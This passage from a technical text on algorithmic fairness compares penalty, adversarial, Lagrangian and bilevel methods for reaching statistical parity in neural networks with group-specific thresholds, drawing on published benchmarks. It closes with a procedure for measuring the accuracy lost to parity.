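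*Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) replaces the decision with tanh(c·max(0, z)), where *c* is a small constant. This function is zero for every negative prediction and levels off at 1 for strongly positive ones. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, it followed the true gap more closely than two older relaxations. *Debiasing Neural Networks using Differentiable Classification Parity Proxies* uses such functions to repair a network after ordinary training, by fine-tuning or pruning it.

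Cho, Hwang and Suh (2020), in *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation*, start from the distribution of scores. Kernel density estimation replaces each score with a small bump centred on it, and the sum of the bumps is a smooth estimate of the distribution. The share of a group's total area that lies above 0.5 then estimates its rate of positive predictions. With normal bumps of width *h*, the estimate is the group's average of

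Φ((ŝ − 0.5)/h),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This average has a gradient. For the two groups in the table it gives a gap of 24 points at h = 0.05 but only 17 at h = 0.1, so the width matters. A narrow bump follows the decisions closely, but it has the same weakness as a steep function because only records near the threshold affect the gradient.

### Penalties on statistical dependence

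Another family of penalties measures how much the scores reveal about the group. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. If the decision is treated as a random draw that is positive with probability ŝ, its mutual information with the group is

I = Σ_a p_a [m_a log(m_a/m) + (1 − m_a) log((1 − m_a)/(1 − m))],

and the update is θ ← θ − η∇(L + λI). This version depends only on the mean scores, so it is zero whenever the soft gap is zero. It also behaves roughly like the square of the soft gap. With equal groups and means of 0.5 and 0.4 it is 0.005, and half that gap gives about a quarter of the value. The push weakens as the gap closes, and with a fixed λ some of the gap usually remains.

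The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares whole distributions. It starts from a kernel, a function that is 1 when two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart, such as exp(−(ŝ_i − ŝ_j)²/2σ²). For two groups, HSIC is proportional to

K₁₁ + K₀₀ − 2K₁₀,

where K₁₁ and K₀₀ are the average similarities within each group and K₁₀ is the average similarity between them. If the distributions are the same, records are as similar across groups as within them, and the expression is zero. For the two groups of four it is 0.21 at σ = 0.2, although their means are equal. The update is the same as before, with HSIC in place of I.

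Under this stricter criterion, the score is independent of the group, so parity holds at every threshold, including any that a bank adopts later. But it requires more than parity at the current threshold. In the previous section's example, the most accurate classifier already accepted half of each group, but an HSIC penalty would still change the scores because they differed between the groups. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026) make the same objection for models that predict a number in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*. Dependence penalties and adversaries push towards full independence, which can reduce accuracy even when the groups' average predictions are already equal.

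### An adversary

An adversary is a second network that tries to predict the protected attribute from the first network's score or from its last hidden layer. If *φ* stands for the adversary's weights and L_adv for its prediction loss, training alternates between two steps:

φ ← φ − η_φ∇L_adv

θ ← θ − η∇(L − λL_adv).

The first step trains the adversary to predict group membership better. The second trains the main network to predict the label well while making group membership harder for the adversary to predict. The weight λ sets the balance between these objectives, but the result also depends on the adversary's size and learning rate. A weak adversary may miss even obvious group information.

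If the adversary can learn nothing, its best strategy is to give every record the groups' overall shares. Its loss is then 0.69 for two equal groups and 0.50 for groups of 80% and 20%. These values are a better guide than the adversary's accuracy, since an adversary that always names the larger group is right 80% of the time in the second case. A loss well above the expected value means that the main network has temporarily misled an adversary that hasn't caught up. The two may then chase each other indefinitely, with the losses rising and falling and the parity gap depending on the epoch at which training stops. (An epoch is one pass through the training data.)

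Buyl and colleagues tried several adversaries and got the most stable results from one with a single hidden layer of 32 units. The NeurIPS meta-review of *A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation* (2020) lists greater stability than adversarial training as one of that method's advantages. A developer who uses an adversary can check the result by freezing the main network and training a new adversary. If the new adversary's loss falls well below the expected value, the scores or hidden layer still contain information about the group. If it doesn't, the result is less conclusive, because the new adversary could be too weak to detect that information.

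### A budget instead of a weight

A developer can also state the largest acceptable gap, ε, and ask for the lowest prediction loss within it. The standard technique introduces a Lagrange multiplier, μ, which acts as a penalty weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. With G for the soft gap, the two steps are

θ ← θ − η∇(L + μG)

μ ← max(0, μ + η_μ(G − ε)).

μ rises while the gap is over budget, which strengthens the penalty, and falls while the gap is under budget, stopping at zero if the constraint isn't needed. With ε = 0.02, η_μ = 0.1 and a current gap of 0.10, one step adds 0.008 to μ. In the worked example, μ would settle at about 0.11. An augmented Lagrangian adds a term proportional to the square of the violation, which helps steady this process.

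The second step uses no gradient, so the algorithm can update μ with the measured parity gap while the weights respond to the soft gap. It must then use the signed difference m₁ − m₀ instead of the absolute value, and allow μ to be positive or negative. For the two groups of four records, the 25-point gap would keep raising μ, and the weights would lower group A's scores and raise group B's even though the mean scores are already equal.

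A budget of 2 points means the same thing on every dataset, but the effect of a penalty weight of 0.11 depends on the groups, the network and even the code. If a program sums the prediction loss over 1,000 records instead of averaging it, the same λ becomes 1,000 times weaker. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) show that a weight can have uneven effects. They trained a small network on ACSIncome records from Oklahoma, with a penalty on the difference in accuracy between white and non-white people.

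| Penalty weight | Prediction loss | Average excess over the permitted difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

Raising the constraint's weight from 0 to 1 halved the excess without visibly increasing the loss. Raising it from 2 to 3 increased the loss by more than a quarter. At 4, the loss was close to its value before training, about 0.7, so the network had learned almost nothing. No one could have predicted these effects from the weight values alone.

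A network can meet the budget on the training records and miss it on new ones. The step sizes also need tuning. In the same setting, one constrained algorithm's prediction loss ranged from 0.41 to 0.68 depending on the step sizes. When Kliachkin and colleagues used data from Virginia, with five groups defined by marital status, a well-tuned penalty performed about as well as the constrained algorithms, but the constrained algorithms were less sensitive to their settings and gave more control over the trade-off.

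### What loss constraints did to parity

That benchmark was designed mainly to compare algorithms for constrained training. In the Oklahoma experiment, Kliachkin and colleagues used 17,917 records, removed race from the inputs and ran each method ten times. Their constraint required the two groups' average prediction losses to differ by no more than 0.005. They chose losses because, unlike rates of positive predictions, losses are continuous.

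A model can have equal losses across groups without satisfying parity. The lender's model in the first section was right for 80% of each group but had a parity gap of 15 points. The benchmark therefore tests how parity changes when a developer constrains something other than parity.

The algorithms differ mainly in how they combine the two aims:

- The augmented Lagrangian method (ALM) follows the scheme above. A smoothed variant, SSL-ALM, also keeps the weights close to a running average of their earlier values.
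- The switching subgradient method checks the constraint on a sample at each step. If the violation is within a tolerance, it takes a step to reduce prediction loss, and otherwise a step to reduce the violation.
- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at each step to find a direction that improves the loss while respecting an approximate constraint.

Kliachkin and colleagues report a parity measure that, by their formula, is half the gap when there are two groups, so the gaps below are twice their published figures.

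| Method | Test accuracy | Parity gap, training (points) | Parity gap, test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 79.1% | 19.0 | 19.6 |
| Penalty on accuracy difference | 78.9% | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 76.1% | 16.4 | 17.2 |
| ALM | 75.6% | 16.6 | 11.6 |
| SSL-ALM | 77.7% | 14.8 | 16.6 |
| Switching subgradient | 78.8% | 19.2 | 20.6 |

No method came near parity. ALM had the smallest gap on the test records and lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Its gap on the training records was 5 points larger, so the smaller test gap may be partly luck.

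The switching subgradient method met its constraint best, but its parity gap was slightly larger than the unconstrained model's. Its scores are also a real example of the soft gap's weakness. Kliachkin and colleagues measured an earth mover's distance of 0.018 between the two groups' predictions on the test records, against 0.183 for the unconstrained model. A difference in means can't exceed this distance, so the soft gap was at most about 2 points, while the parity gap was over 20. The scores were bunched in the middle of the range, where a tiny difference between groups can put many more people from one group above the threshold.

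These results show that a fairness constraint on losses is no substitute for a constraint on parity. They provide little evidence about how well the same algorithms would enforce parity if it were constrained directly. Kliachkin and colleagues also point out that no existing algorithm has convergence guarantees for the general problem, in which the loss and the constraint both depend on a neural network and are both estimated from samples.

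### Bilevel training

In the methods so far, every weight in the network responds to both prediction loss and disparity. Yazdani-Jahromi, Rajabi and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Bilevel Neural Network (FairBiNN)*, divide the work between layers. Most layers are accuracy layers, with weights θ_a, and one or a few are fairness layers, with weights θ_f. The formal problem is

minimise L(θ_a, θ_f*) over θ_a, where θ_f* minimises G(θ_a, θ_f) over θ_f.

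It is a bilevel problem because the solution of one minimisation appears inside another. The published algorithm alternates between two simple steps, each on its own batch:

θ_a ← θ_a − η_a∇L

θ_f ← θ_f − η_f∇G.

G is the soft gap, so FairBiNN misses whatever the soft gap misses. G also doesn't reward accuracy, so fairness layers that fully minimised it could give everyone the same score. They don't because they are updated slowly. On Adult, the learning rate was 0.001 for the accuracy layers and 0.00001 for the fairness layer.

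A separate setting, also called η, controls the strength of the fairness objective. On Adult, η = 1,000 gave a gap of 1.2 points and an accuracy of 82.9%. On Heritage Health, a table of patient records with nine age groups, the recommended value of 700 left a gap of 23 points. So η is no easier to interpret than a penalty weight.

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues present a theorem that their method can match or beat what they call the Lagrangian approach, meaning a penalty with a fixed weight rather than a budget with an adjustable multiplier. They assume, among other things, that the prediction loss is strictly convex near its minimum and that the fairness layers take very small steps. Two parts of the proof are hard to accept. In one, they conclude that any change that lowers the fairness loss also lowers the prediction loss, which would mean there is no trade-off. In the other, they treat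 a single small step that reduces the fairness loss as if it had reached the minimum.

The experimental evidence for FairBiNN is stronger. With the same architecture and number of weights, it was more accurate than the fixed penalty at the same gap on both datasets, and each epoch took about as long. It is not yet known whether FairBiNN would also beat a well-tuned budget.

| Method | Main setting | What the setting means |
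|---|---|---|
| Soft gap penalty | λ | Prediction loss worth accepting to remove one unit of soft gap |
| HSIC or mutual information | λ, and a kernel width for HSIC | The same exchange, for a quantity with no everyday unit |
| Adversary | λ, adversary's size and learning rate | Weight on making the group hard to predict |
| Lagrange multiplier | ε | Largest permitted gap, in percentage points |
| FairBiNN | η and the fairness layers' learning rate | Strength and speed of the fairness layers' updates |

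### How training goes wrong

Batches that are too small are a common cause of failure. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the data, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the true soft gap is zero. A batch of 100 has about ten members of the group, and chance alone produces an average absolute soft gap of about 8 points. The average falls to 2.5 points with 1,024 records and 1.2 with 4,096. Because the penalty uses the absolute value of the gap, noise in either direction increases it, and the network can reduce it by moving all its scores closer together.

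Buyl and colleagues measured this effect on a test set of 39,133 records. Small batches overstated the penalty, but the average penalty came close to the full-data value at a batch size of about 1,024. They used 4,096 to be safe. A batch gap that stays well above the gap on the whole training set suggests that the batches are too small. If there isn't enough memory for larger batches, a developer can sample equal numbers from each group when estimating the gap, as Kliachkin and colleagues did for their constraints.

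Squeezing the scores together can end in collapse, where the network gives everyone nearly the same score. Every penalty in this section is then close to zero, and balanced accuracy falls to 50%. A high prediction loss is another sign of collapse. In the Oklahoma data, 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of non-white people had positive labels, so a constant score equal to the overall base rate would have had a loss of at most 0.62. The network with a penalty weight of 4 did worse, with a loss of 0.676. Those runs lasted only 30 seconds, and more training might have helped.

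A warm-up makes collapse less likely. Buyl and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and set λ to zero for the first 20, so that the network had learned something before the penalty began. A network's decisions can also collapse on their own, when every score falls below 0.5 but the records keep their order. AUC then looks normal while the rate of positive predictions is zero, so a developer should check both.

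A different kind of failure appears when a developer trains many networks with different penalty weights to trace a frontier. The results may cluster at the two ends, with nothing in between. Wei and Niethammer (2020), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, attribute this to the weighted sum itself. Suppose training could produce only three models:

| Model | Error | Parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
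| First | 15% | 12 |
| Second | 18% | 7 |
| Third | 20% | 0 |

Minimising error + λ × gap never selects the second model, because it beats the first only if λ is above 0.6 and the third only if λ is below 0.29. The second model lies above the straight line between the other two, in a non-convex part of the frontier. A similar problem arises when a Lagrange multiplier is used with a budget of 7 points. The multiplier stays near 0.42, where the first and third models score equally on the objective, and training may swing between them.

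Wei and Niethammer replace the sum with the larger of two terms, a method called Chebyshev scalarisation:

minimise max{(1 − λ)R, λU}.

R and U are the prediction loss and the unfairness measure, each rescaled to run from about 0 to 1. Wei and Niethammer take the ranges from two preliminary runs, one minimising only the loss and the other only unfairness. At each step, the algorithm reduces whichever term is currently larger. In the example, with error in place of loss, the second model has R = 0.6 and U = 0.58. At λ = 0.5 its larger term is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for each of the other models, so the method selects it. Every point on the frontier corresponds to some value of λ, but evenly spaced values tend to produce clustered points. Wei and Niethammer space the values roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

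The previous section showed that the frontier over all classifiers is convex if random choices between classifiers are allowed. Without random choices, the frontier for a particular network architecture can be non-convex. In the example, using the first model for a random 7/12 of people and the third for the rest gives a gap of at most 7 points and an error of 17.1%, which is better than the second model. The Chebyshev method is therefore most useful to a developer who can't assign applicants to models at random.

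## Choosing between constrained training and group-specific thresholds

A developer can also train the most accurate network possible, with no fairness term, and then give each group its own threshold. If the network's scores were the true probabilities, no other group-aware classifier that satisfies statistical parity could be more accurate, as the derivation of the optimal thresholds showed. But a real network only estimates those probabilities, so experiments are needed to determine whether constrained training does better in practice.

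### Setting thresholds on a trained network

As in the procedure for estimating the unavoidable cost, the developer trains a range of unconstrained, group-aware models, keeps the one with the highest validation accuracy, and uses the validation records to find the smallest *t* that meets the limit. The developer then measures the final accuracy and gap on separate test records. When the model is in use, the decision-maker looks up each applicant's group and applies that group's threshold.

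The threshold formula assumes calibrated scores. For exact parity, a developer can avoid the formula by accepting the same highest-scoring share of each group, trying many values for that share and keeping the most accurate one. The result then depends only on how the model ranks people within each group. In the worked example with uniform scores, this search would give a share of about 44.4%.

A gap that just meets the limit on the validation records will exceed it on new records about half the time. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, therefore aim below the limit, with a margin that shrinks as the number of records grows. They tested this on Adult with an equal opportunity limit of 4 points. Their group-aware classifier had an average gap of 2.7 points, and 95% of runs were below 6.0. The threshold method of Zeng and colleagues, which has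 no margin, averaged 5.8 points, and 95% of runs were below 11.5. (Some of this spread is noise in the test records.)

Developers can use sampling error to roughly estimate the safety margin they need for parity. With 5,000 validation records in each group and acceptance rates near 40%, the standard error of the gap between the groups' acceptance rates is about 1 point. A developer who wants to be 95% sure that the true gap is under 5 points should aim for a validation gap of about 3.4 points.

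If the parity limit changes later, the developer only has to repeat the threshold search, which takes seconds. With a penalty, each new setting requires training another network.

### Two errors in earlier comparisons

Since Hardt and colleagues proposed post-processing in 2016, hundreds of papers have reported improvements on it. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt identify two common errors in how those papers compare other methods with post-processing.

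One error is to compare methods at different levels of disparity. Researchers usually applied post-processing to reach exact equality, partly because popular software offered no easy way to relax it, and compared the result with constrained models that still had some disparity. In the worked example, thresholds at exact parity give an accuracy of 72.78%. A constrained network with a 6.25-point gap in selection rates could reach 73.04% and look better, although each method has the highest accuracy possible for its gap. Cruz and Hardt avoid this error with a linear program that finds the best group-specific decisions for any permitted level of disparity.

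The other error is to compare methods built on different models. A constrained model based on a strong learner can beat group-specific thresholds applied to a weak one, even if the constraint is badly designed. Cruz and Hardt address this with a method they call unprocessing. They keep the constrained model's scores and choose the most accurate threshold for each group, ignoring fairness. This yields the unconstrained classifier implicit in the constrained one. They can then post-process the same scores to any level of disparity and compare the two methods on the same underlying model.

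The idealised network from the previous section shows why this can work. In the worked example, a penalty weight of 0.11 produces exact parity without changing the order of the scores within either group. Thresholds of about 0.445 for group A and 0.555 for group B therefore restore every decision the unconstrained classifier made.

Unprocessing also helps evaluate a constrained network when no unconstrained version is available. The resulting gain in accuracy is an estimate of how much the parity constraint lowered the network's accuracy. If an ordinary network trained on the same data is even more accurate than the unprocessed one, the constraint probably made the scores themselves worse.

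### Eleven thousand models

Cruz and Hardt used four kinds of model: gradient-boosted trees, random forests (which average many decision trees), neural networks and logistic regression. They trained each kind without constraints and combined them with five fairness methods:

- Learned fair representations re-encode the records to hide group membership. They work with all four kinds of model.
- The correlation remover subtracts the part of each column that is linearly related to the group. It also works with all four.
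- Exponentiated gradient trains a series of models on reweighted records and chooses among them at random for each prediction. It works with all four.
- Grid search trains a model for each of many weightings and keeps the best. Cruz and Hardt used it with every kind except neural networks.
- FairGBM builds the constraint into the training of boosted trees and works only with them.

That makes 16 combinations, or 20 with the four unconstrained models. For each of the 20, they trained 50 versions with randomly chosen settings, which gave 1,000 models in each of 11 scenarios. Ten scenarios came from the five ACS tasks, each run once with the four largest racial groups and once with only the two largest. The last used a medical survey of 49,075 records to predict heavy use of health services.

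In each scenario, Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models, picked the one with the highest validation accuracy without considering fairness, and post-processed only that model to a range of disparity levels. Its test accuracy matched or beat that of every other model at every level, within 95% confidence intervals.

The evidence is stronger in some scenarios than in others. With two groups, the most accurate models for ACSMobility and ACSEmployment had disparities below 1 point before any intervention, so there was little to correct. The confidence intervals on the medical survey were wide. ACSIncome was a harder test, with an initial disparity of 38 points across four groups and 16 points across two.

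In the main experiment with four groups, the best model on every task used boosted trees rather than a neural network. On three of the five tasks, that model had been trained with a fairness method, the correlation remover twice and grid search once. Cruz and Hardt conclude that the fairness method had produced more accurate scores there. One possible reason is the extra computing time, since exponentiated gradient and grid search took ten to a hundred times as long as ordinary training. A developer could include models trained with fairness methods among the candidates and unprocess them before choosing.

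Cruz and Hardt tested equalized odds, not statistical parity. They also didn't include the neural network penalties and adversaries described in the previous section, and they report a full separate comparison only for boosted trees. Someone who has to use a neural network therefore can't learn from their results how thresholds on the best network compare with a well-trained constrained one.

There are still good reasons to expect a similar result for parity. Under both criteria, the best group-aware rule applies group-specific thresholds to the true scores, with randomisation if necessary. Parity thresholds should also be easier to estimate, because equalized odds requires reliable estimates of rates within subsets such as the truly positive members of the smallest group.

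Constrained training can be more accurate than group-specific thresholds when the model is too limited to learn good scores. Suppose a model can use only one column, and two equally sized groups have base rates of 70% and 30%. Predicting from the group column gives 70% accuracy. Predicting from a test result, which the same share of each group passes, gives 69%. Unconstrained training picks the group column, so everyone in a group gets the same score. Thresholds can then reach parity only by accepting everyone, rejecting everyone, or accepting people at random, and accuracy falls to 50%. Constrained training would pick the test result and keep 69%. Cruz and Hardt acknowledge that such counterexamples exist, and suggest that none appeared in their data because boosted trees come close to the true scores on tables of this kind. Constrained training is more likely to be the more accurate choice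 with a very small network, or with too few records to learn good scores.

### Experiments under parity

Zeng and colleagues tested parity directly, using three methods they designed to aim at the optimal thresholds. The first resamples the training records, the second weights errors during training, and the third trains an ordinary model and sets the thresholds afterwards. In the second method, if a group's target threshold is T, a false positive in that group has weight T and a false negative has weight 1 − T. The expected loss is then T(1 − *s*) for accepting someone with score *s* and (1 − T)*s* for refusing them, so accepting is better exactly when *s* is above T.

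On simulated data, where they could calculate the best possible accuracy, the three methods gave almost identical results with logistic regression.

| Permitted gap (points) | Best possible accuracy | Resampling | Weighted training | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.7% | 72.2% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| 10 | 73.6% | 73.5% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| 20 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
| 30 | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% |

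Constrained training and group-specific thresholds are equally accurate if the training is designed to learn the right decision rule and the model suits the data.

Zeng and colleagues then trained small neural networks with 32 hidden units on Adult, COMPAS and Law School, where the task is to predict admission from test scores, grades and other columns. They defined the groups by sex on Adult and by race on the other two datasets, and repeated each experiment with 50 random splits. The table shows how closely two of the methods matched a target gap on the test records.

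| Dataset | Target gap (points) | Weighted training | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Adult | 4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Adult | 8 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| COMPAS | 0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 6 | 8.7 | 6.2 |
| COMPAS | 12 | 13.0 | 11.6 |
| Law School | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Law School | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Law School | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Group-specific thresholds came closer to the target gap in eight of the nine rows. The 3-point gap on COMPAS at a target of zero could be due to chance. The test set has only about 2,000 people, and in a sample that small, a classifier with exact parity would show an average gap of about 2 points.

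Zeng and colleagues mainly compared accuracy between methods of the same type. Their thresholds performed about as well as two other post-processing methods. Weighted training did better than a kernel density penalty and adversarial training on COMPAS, and about as well on the other two datasets. The kernel density method lost accuracy abruptly as the parity gap approached zero, and adversarial training never came close to exact parity. These results suggest that common training methods have difficulty near exact parity, but they don't show whether thresholds or constrained training is more accurate.

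*Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) compares the two methods more directly, using face images. Networks were trained on eight tasks, such as predicting whether a person is smiling, with the goal of cutting the parity gap by 50% and by 80%. Group-specific thresholds reached both goals on every task. A penalty on the squared soft gap, tried at twelve strengths, achieved the 50% cut on five tasks and the 80% cut on one. On the five tasks where both methods achieved the 50% cut, thresholds were more accurate on three and the penalty on two. The penalty's main weakness was therefore that it often missed the target reduction. Image networks may behave differently from networks for tabular data, but the same problem occurred on Adult and COMPAS.

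If the classifier may use the protected attribute, group-specific thresholds on the most accurate model are the sensible first choice. A constrained network should be preferred only if it is more accurate at the same statistical parity gap.

### When the classifier may not use the protected attribute

A decision-maker may not know an applicant's group, or may not be allowed to use it. The training records can still include it. Let *g* be the probability that a person belongs to group 1, given the other columns, and let *s* now be the probability of a positive label given those same columns. Zeng and colleagues prove that the optimal group-blind rule accepts a person when

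s > 1/2 + (t/2)[g/p₁ − (1 − g)/p₀],

which simplifies to

s > 1/2 + t(g − p₁)/(2p₁p₀).

If the columns contain no information about a person's group, *g* equals p₁ and the threshold stays at 1/2. If they fully determine the group, *g* is 1 or 0 and the rule gives the same two thresholds as before. Between these extremes, the threshold rises linearly with the probability that the person belongs to the group with the higher acceptance rate.

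Post-processing is therefore still possible without the protected attribute. A developer can train one network to estimate *s* and another to estimate *g*, then search for *t*. With imperfect estimates, the gap may not shrink steadily as *t* rises, so Hou and Zhang suggest trying a grid of values. They found that repeated halving also worked well.

The worked example, where scores run up to 1 in group A and 0.8 in group B, shows how much the accuracy loss can grow. Suppose the columns determine each person's score and include a proxy for group, such as neighborhood, that is correct some of the time. The thresholds in the table apply to scores up to 0.8.

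| How often the proxy is right | Threshold if it points to A | Threshold if it points to B | Parity cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.556 | 0.444 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.565 | 0.428 | 0.54 |
| 70% | 0.593 | 0.349 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.454 | 0.454 | 4.3 |

A poor proxy for group membership increases the accuracy lost to parity because many of the changed decisions affect the wrong group. When the proxy is right 70% of the time, 30% of group B face the stricter threshold of 0.593, although the adjustment is meant to help group B.

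In the last row, the proxy is useless, so the only clue to a person's group is a score above 0.8, which nobody in group B has. The optimal rule rejects applicants with scores between 0.80 and 0.91 because those scores show that they belong to group A, even though it accepts applicants with scores between 0.46 and 0.80.

Divol and Gaucher (2024) study this behavior in general in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*. They show that the best group-blind predictions under parity depend on an estimate of the protected attribute, which they describe as indirect disparate treatment, and that these predictions may not preserve the original ranking of candidates. They also show that giving false positives more weight can lead the optimal rule to accept someone it previously refused, even though it accepts fewer people overall. A lender who changes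 the relative weight of false positives and false negatives therefore can't always keep the same fair score and just move the threshold.

### The extra cost of estimating the group

These accuracy losses hold only if the developer knows *s* and *g* exactly. In practice the developer has to estimate both, and Hou and Zhang analyse how much accuracy this loses. In their upper bound, *t* multiplies the errors in enforcing the constraint. Under parity, *t* is never larger than the smaller group's share when the rule is group-aware, but a group-blind rule can need a much larger *t*. In the worked example, *t* rises from 0.056 when the group is known to 0.41 when the proxy is useless.

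A group-blind rule also requires a harder estimate, because it needs *g* for every possible row. Apart from the scores, a group-aware rule for parity needs only each group's share of the population, and the error in a share halves when the number of records quadruples. If *g* depends on ten numerical columns and is known only to have no sudden jumps or very steep slopes, halving its error can take about 4,000 times as many records. Real tables are usually easier than this worst case, since a few columns often contain most of the information about the group.

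Hou and Zhang proved their upper bounds for several criteria, including parity, but their lower bounds and experiments are for equal opportunity. One simulation used 1,000 training records and another 1,000 for setting the rule. It gave these error rates:

| Permitted gap in true-positive rates (points) | Best possible, group-aware | Best possible, group-blind | Trained, group-aware | Trained, group-blind |
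|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15.5% | 21.7% | 17.0% | 25.3% |
| 8 | 16.1% | 26.3% | 18.3% | 31.2% |

Tightening the limit from 20 points to 8 raised the lowest possible error by 0.6 points when the protected attribute was used and by 4.6 points when it wasn't. The trained classifiers lost more accuracy than this in both cases, and the one without the attribute lost the most.

On Adult, by contrast, the two versions had the same error of 15.1% at a limit of 4 points. One likely reason is that Adult has a column with the values "husband" and "wife", which makes sex easy to infer for many people. Another is that tightening the limit barely raised either error, as both were 15.0% at a limit of 10 points. A developer with a different table should check how well its columns predict the group before assuming that a group-blind version will be just as accurate.

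### Networks that infer the group

The optimal group-blind rule depends on *g*, so a network that approximates it must encode some information about each person's group. Lohaus and colleagues looked for this information in image networks trained with the penalty on the squared soft gap. They chose nine attributes from a set of celebrity photographs and formed all 72 ordered pairs, with one attribute as the label and the other as the protected attribute. For each pair, they trained networks at twelve penalty strengths. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the network's last hidden layer.

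In 71 of the 72 experiments, the protected attribute was easier to recover from networks trained with stronger penalties, and the trend was statistically significant in 62. In one experiment, where the label was "attractive" and the protected attribute was sex, the penalty made the decisions more equal but raised the accuracy of recovering sex by more than 8 points, to 98%.

Lohaus and colleagues then built a network that does this openly. It has two outputs, or heads, on the same last hidden layer. One head gives the usual output *z* for the label, and the other gives an estimate ĝ of the protected attribute. After ordinary training, they combine the heads as

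z + a₁ĝ + a₂

and accept a person when the sum is above zero. A search on validation data finds the values of a₁ and a₂ that give the highest accuracy within the permitted gap. Both heads are weighted sums of the same hidden units, so they can be merged into one. The result has the same architecture as an ordinary network and doesn't need the protected attribute as an input. Near a score of 1/2, *z* is roughly 4(s − 1/2), so this sum is also close to the optimal group-blind rule. When the required cut in the gap was 80%, the merged network's accuracy was within 0.8 points of group-specific thresholds on all eight tasks.

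With suitable weights, the two-headed network reproduced a penalised network's decisions about as well as retraining that network from a new random start did. Lohaus and colleagues therefore used it as a model of the penalised networks, replacing each person's ĝ with a typical value for the other group and counting the changed decisions. For the networks with the smallest gaps, up to 30% of decisions changed, compared with about 7% from retraining alone. When the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 points to 10, few decisions changed, and it was hard to tell whether the network was treating the groups differently.

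These findings come from image experiments with the penalty and one method that changes training labels. Lohaus and colleagues don't expect them to hold for methods, such as adversarial training, that remove group information from the last hidden layer, though earlier layers might still encode the group. In tabular data, the effect should depend on how much the columns reveal about the group.

US law distinguishes disparate impact, the unequal effect of a neutral practice, from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group. A 1991 amendment to Title VII forbids "different cutoff scores" on employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, even to remedy inequality. Lohaus and colleagues argue that their two-headed network violates this rule and that inferring the group is no defense. They argue that using a penalized network that makes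 the same decisions is also disparate treatment, because courts can infer intent from systematic behavior. They cite Kroll and colleagues' opposing view that designing nondiscrimination into an algorithm from the start is safer than adjusting its scores afterwards, but reply that this view relies on nobody knowing how the network reaches its decisions. They accept one narrow defense, which applies when the training labels are known to be biased. In that case, people with similar unconstrained scores may not be "similarly situated", so different decisions about them may be lawful. The federal actions of 2026 concern disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion and the EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines weaken one reason for an American employer to seek parity, but neither can repeal the statutory ban on separate cutoffs. An employer therefore shouldn't assume that replacing group-specific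 thresholds with constrained training removes the legal risk.

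## Measuring the parity cost and its side effects

The accuracy lost to parity is the difference between two measured accuracies, whether a developer uses group-specific thresholds or a constrained network. This difference is often smaller than the error in either measurement, so the design of the experiment matters as much as the method being tested.

### The procedure

1. Divide the records at random into training, validation and test sets, with similar shares of each group and label in all three. Compute the column means, standard deviations and category lists from the training records alone.
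2. Train many unconstrained models with different sizes, learning rates and training lengths, and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy.
3. Sweep the constraint setting, such as the penalty weight λ or the budget ε, from no constraint to a level that closes the gap. Tune the constrained models as thoroughly as the unconstrained one.
4. Fix the target gaps in advance, for example 10, 5 and 2 points. For each target, keep the most accurate model whose validation gap is within it.
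5. Only then use the test records. On them, measure the accuracy, balanced accuracy and signed gap of the chosen models, the unconstrained model and a trivial baseline.
6. Repeat everything with new random splits and new seeds. (A seed fixes a program's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches.) Subtract the constrained accuracy from the unconstrained accuracy within each repetition, and report the mean and spread of these differences.

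Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, follow much of this order on Adult. They use 60% of the records for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, fix five budgets before looking at the test set, and choose each network by its validation results. They repeat the experiment with three seeds, each with a different split. Three repetitions can show that a large effect is consistent, but they give a poor estimate of the spread. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the measured one.

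Poor tuning of the unconstrained network in step 2 leads developers to underestimate the parity cost. Suppose a constrained network reaches 84.0% accuracy, while an unconstrained one reaches 84.2% with default settings and 85.0% when well tuned. The parity cost is 1 percentage point, but a developer who uses the default network as the baseline will report 0.2 percentage points.

Comparing methods at different gaps was one of the two errors Cruz and Hardt identified, and it is easy to repeat because two methods rarely have the same gap. Interpolation allows a comparison at the same gap. If one method has 83.0% accuracy at a gap of 4.1 points and 83.9% at 7.3 points, a straight line between them gives 83.4% at 5.5 points. A second method with 83.5% accuracy at 5.5 points is then only 0.1 points more accurate. The line is a fair standard if the developer may choose at random between the first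 method's two models for each person.

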